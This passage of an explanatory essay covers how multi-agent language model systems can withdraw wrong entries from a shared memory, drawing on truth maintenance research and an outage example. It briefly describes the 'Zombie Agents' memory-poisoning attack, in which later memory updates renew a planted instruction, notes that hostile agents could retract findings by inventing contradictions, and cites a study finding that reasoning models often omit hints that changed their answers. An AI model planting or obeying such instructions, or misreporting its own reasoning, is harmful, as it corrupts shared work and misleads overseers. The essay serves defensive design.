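Under the first rule, entry 1 would remain for as long as the database agent maintained that it was correct. Under the second, the repair agent could retract it for the whole team as soon as it found the conflict. But a hostile agent could retract the certificate finding just as easily by inventing a contradiction. The rules suit agents that make honest mistakes. A system that might contain hostile agents would also have to control which entries each agent may withdraw.

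A shared memory allows a simpler arrangement, because the reasons can stay in the store. A project report in Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a prototype that Micah Brodsky and Gerald Jay Sussman built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 2011 and 2014. Several agents query one network of facts, and each has its own "worldview", the set of premises it accepts. In such a system, the repair agent could stop accepting a and immediately stop seeing B, while the database agent continued to see both, without either having to persuade the other first.

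### Snapshots and derivation graphs

Language model systems have mostly not adopted this kind of record. In a survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found that research concentrates on accumulating and retrieving stored state. They call rollback, which returns the memory to an earlier state, "the rarest capability". They also warn that content from a deleted record can survive in material derived from it.

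The simplest remedy is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole store. This requires no record of which entries came from which, so it removes wrong conclusions even if nobody knows why the agents drew them. It also removes everything else written since the snapshot. If the outage team restored its log to 14:04, entry 1 and the entries derived from it would disappear, but so would any record of the rejected certificate. Lin and colleagues point out that a restored snapshot may also bring back information that a user had asked the system to erase.

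Snapshots also don't help much if the contamination is old. The team has to know when the first wrong entry was added, and the longer ago that was, the more good work it loses by restoring an earlier snapshot.

A derivation graph is more selective. It links each entry to the entries it came from, as in the MemLineage design, so software can follow the links forward from a bad entry. But unlike Doyle's justifications, a plain list of parents doesn't show which parents are enough to support an entry. If the graph shows only that C came from B, D and E, and B is withdrawn, the software cannot tell whether C needed all three or whether E was enough. It must either delete C or ask an agent to derive it again. To retract entries accurately, the system has to store each independent reason for an entry separately.

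Some memories have no entries to link. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which stores what it has learned by updating a matrix of numbers. To correct one fact, an engineer would first need evidence of which updates produced it. Text summaries are easier to repair if their sources still exist, because software can compare the two.

A repair may not last, either. In an attack called Zombie Agents, later updates to the memory renew an instruction that the attacker planted. If the software removes the original but leaves a copy that feeds into the next update, the instruction can return. Software that removes an entry should therefore check later writes for the same claim or instruction.

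### Finding the entry to withdraw

All these methods start from a known bad entry, but a team often knows only that the task failed. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the source of a failure by reading the logs of multi-agent systems. The best accuracy was 53.5% for finding the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

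Yu and colleagues' method reached 77% for agents, but they had deliberately disabled one agent's function, so the two results are not directly comparable. Neither figure for agents determines which entry to withdraw. The database agent wrote a wrong diagnosis and a correct connection count, and retracting everything it wrote would remove both.

A system that records its reasons can use the failure as evidence, as de Kleer did with circuits. The team expected checkout to recover because it assumed that the release was to blame, that the rollback had taken effect, and that no new fault had appeared. Checkout did not recover, so at least one of those assumptions is false. De Kleer's fault-finder then looked for the most informative measurement for testing the unverified assumptions. Here, the repair agent could confirm which version of the code was running. If the old version was running, the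 diagnosis would be the assumption most likely to be wrong, and the obvious next test would be to check the list of programs holding connections.

This narrows the search without making a model guess from a long log, but it works only for assumptions that somebody recorded. If nobody had recorded that the rollback was supposed to restore checkout, its failure to do so would not contradict any entry in the store.

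### Do agents stop using a withdrawn claim?

When Doyle's system marks a node "out", the problem solver can no longer use it. But a language model agent that has already read entry 1 still has the entry's text in its context window, along with any reasoning it has based on that text. A notice withdrawing entry 1 adds more text, which the model must weigh against the rest.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 language models by giving them some premises and then a further fact that might or might not undermine the original conclusion. The models generally had trouble revising correctly, and those that were better at dropping undermined conclusions often also dropped conclusions they should have kept. In the outage, an agent told that A and B are withdrawn might likewise wrongly abandon C. These models are now old, and current ones may do much better,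 but a test of retraction should still measure separately how often a model keeps undermined conclusions and how often it drops ones that still hold.

The general warning in Argha's talk reduced contamination but did not eliminate it. A definite statement that a claim is wrong should work better. But an agent that relied on the claim may already have narrowed its search or made a plan because of it, and the statement does not identify which of those decisions to reconsider.

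Starting again with a fresh context window is safer. The orchestrator can give the agent its task and the entries that haven't been withdrawn, but nothing the agent wrote while relying on entry 1. The agent loses some good work, and the system has to process the text again.

Even then, the system should rebuild the model's internal state from the cleaned text. Many systems save time by caching the intermediate results of processing a passage and reusing them. Lin and colleagues cite research in which a model sometimes made different decisions when it reused a cached state than when it recomputed the state from the same visible text, because the cached state carried information from its original context. A cached passage could therefore preserve some influence from entry 1 even if entry 1 no longer appeared in the prompt.

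### Can agents state their own reasons?

In a classical system, the problem solver applied a rule to known inputs, so it could report its justification exactly. A language model produces an entry from everything in its context window. It can list the entries it relied on, but the list is also generated text and may be wrong.

In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint had changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Agents that share a memory may report their sources better when the system explicitly asks for them, and newer models may differ, but these rates would be far too low to reliably retract the entries built on a wrong one.

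When agents fail to record some dependences, conclusions further from a withdrawn entry are harder to trace. If agents record each dependence independently with probability q, the chance that a path of k links is fully recorded is qᵏ. A conclusion three steps from the withdrawn entry therefore has a 73% chance of being found by following the links if q = 0.9, and about a 13% chance if q = 0.5.

Software could avoid the omissions by recording every entry that was in an agent's context window when it wrote its own. This record would be complete but would show far too many dependencies. The release agent's note that a query had changed would be recorded as depending on everything earlier in the log, including entry 1, although anyone can verify the change in the code. After a few rounds, withdrawing almost any early entry would mean withdrawing the rest of the log too.

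A better option is to use so few inputs that the system can accurately record all of them as the justification. An agent could explore freely, then pass its conclusion and the two or three entries it cites to a fresh model call that receives nothing else. If that call can reproduce the conclusion, the system stores those entries as one justification. If it cannot, the agent has left something out or has not established the conclusion. The fresh call might still use knowledge from training or make the same reasoning error as the agent. Given "the database is full" and "there was a release at 13:50", a copy of the database agent's model might well repeat entry 1. The system would then have an accurate record of the faulty reasoning, so it could at least withdraw the conclusion later, along with anything based on it.

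The extra model calls take time and money, so a system may reserve them for entries that could lead to an important action. Doyle later criticised traditional truth maintenance for a related waste, since enforcing consistency everywhere may mean reconsidering every belief or part of a plan at each step. Doyle proposed revising only beliefs and plans that were worth the effort. After entry 1 is withdrawn, the team should recheck the note for future incidents before it rechecks a comment that nobody will read again.

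### What remains after a retraction

A wrong entry can keep agents from finding things, and the system has no node to mark as out for a finding that was never made. Because of entry 1, the release agent searched only the parts of the release that touched the database. Withdrawing the entry removes what the agent found there but does not supply what a wider search would have found. De Kleer describes the same difficulty in classical systems. When a program returns to a line of reasoning it had abandoned, the system can restore the conclusions already drawn, but not those the program had yet to draw. It is hard to find these gaps without redoing the whole computation. For the outage team, a retraction should therefore create new work as well as cancel old conclusions, for example by having the network agent check the certificate again.

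Summaries are hard to repair because they combine many sources in one piece of text. Suppose a handbook page draws on 20 incident notes, one of which wrongly gives the release as the cause. If the system records a single justification that lists all 20 notes, withdrawing the incorrect note removes the whole page, including the sound advice. If the system leaves the page unchanged, the bad advice stays. The team can rewrite the page from the other 19 notes, or store each recommendation separately with its own sources.

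An agent may also have copied entry 1 out of the store, into a message, a code comment or a report to a manager. The system of Malheiro and colleagues could send withdrawals because each agent kept a list of interested agents. To do the same, a shared log needs a record of who has read each entry, but even that record would not show where a reader then copied it.

Actions are the hardest to take back. A truth maintenance system can mark "undo the release" as out as soon as A no longer holds, but the shop will still be running the old code. Ding and colleagues argue that a system's effects on the outside world should stay traceable to the stored state that authorised them. If the log linked the rollback to entry 1, withdrawing the entry could alert the repair agent that the rollback had lost its justification. The agent could not simply reverse it, because other agents might since have made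 changes that depend on the old code. It would have to decide what to do based on the shop's current state, and for some actions, such as a payment to a fraudster's account, there may be nothing it can do.
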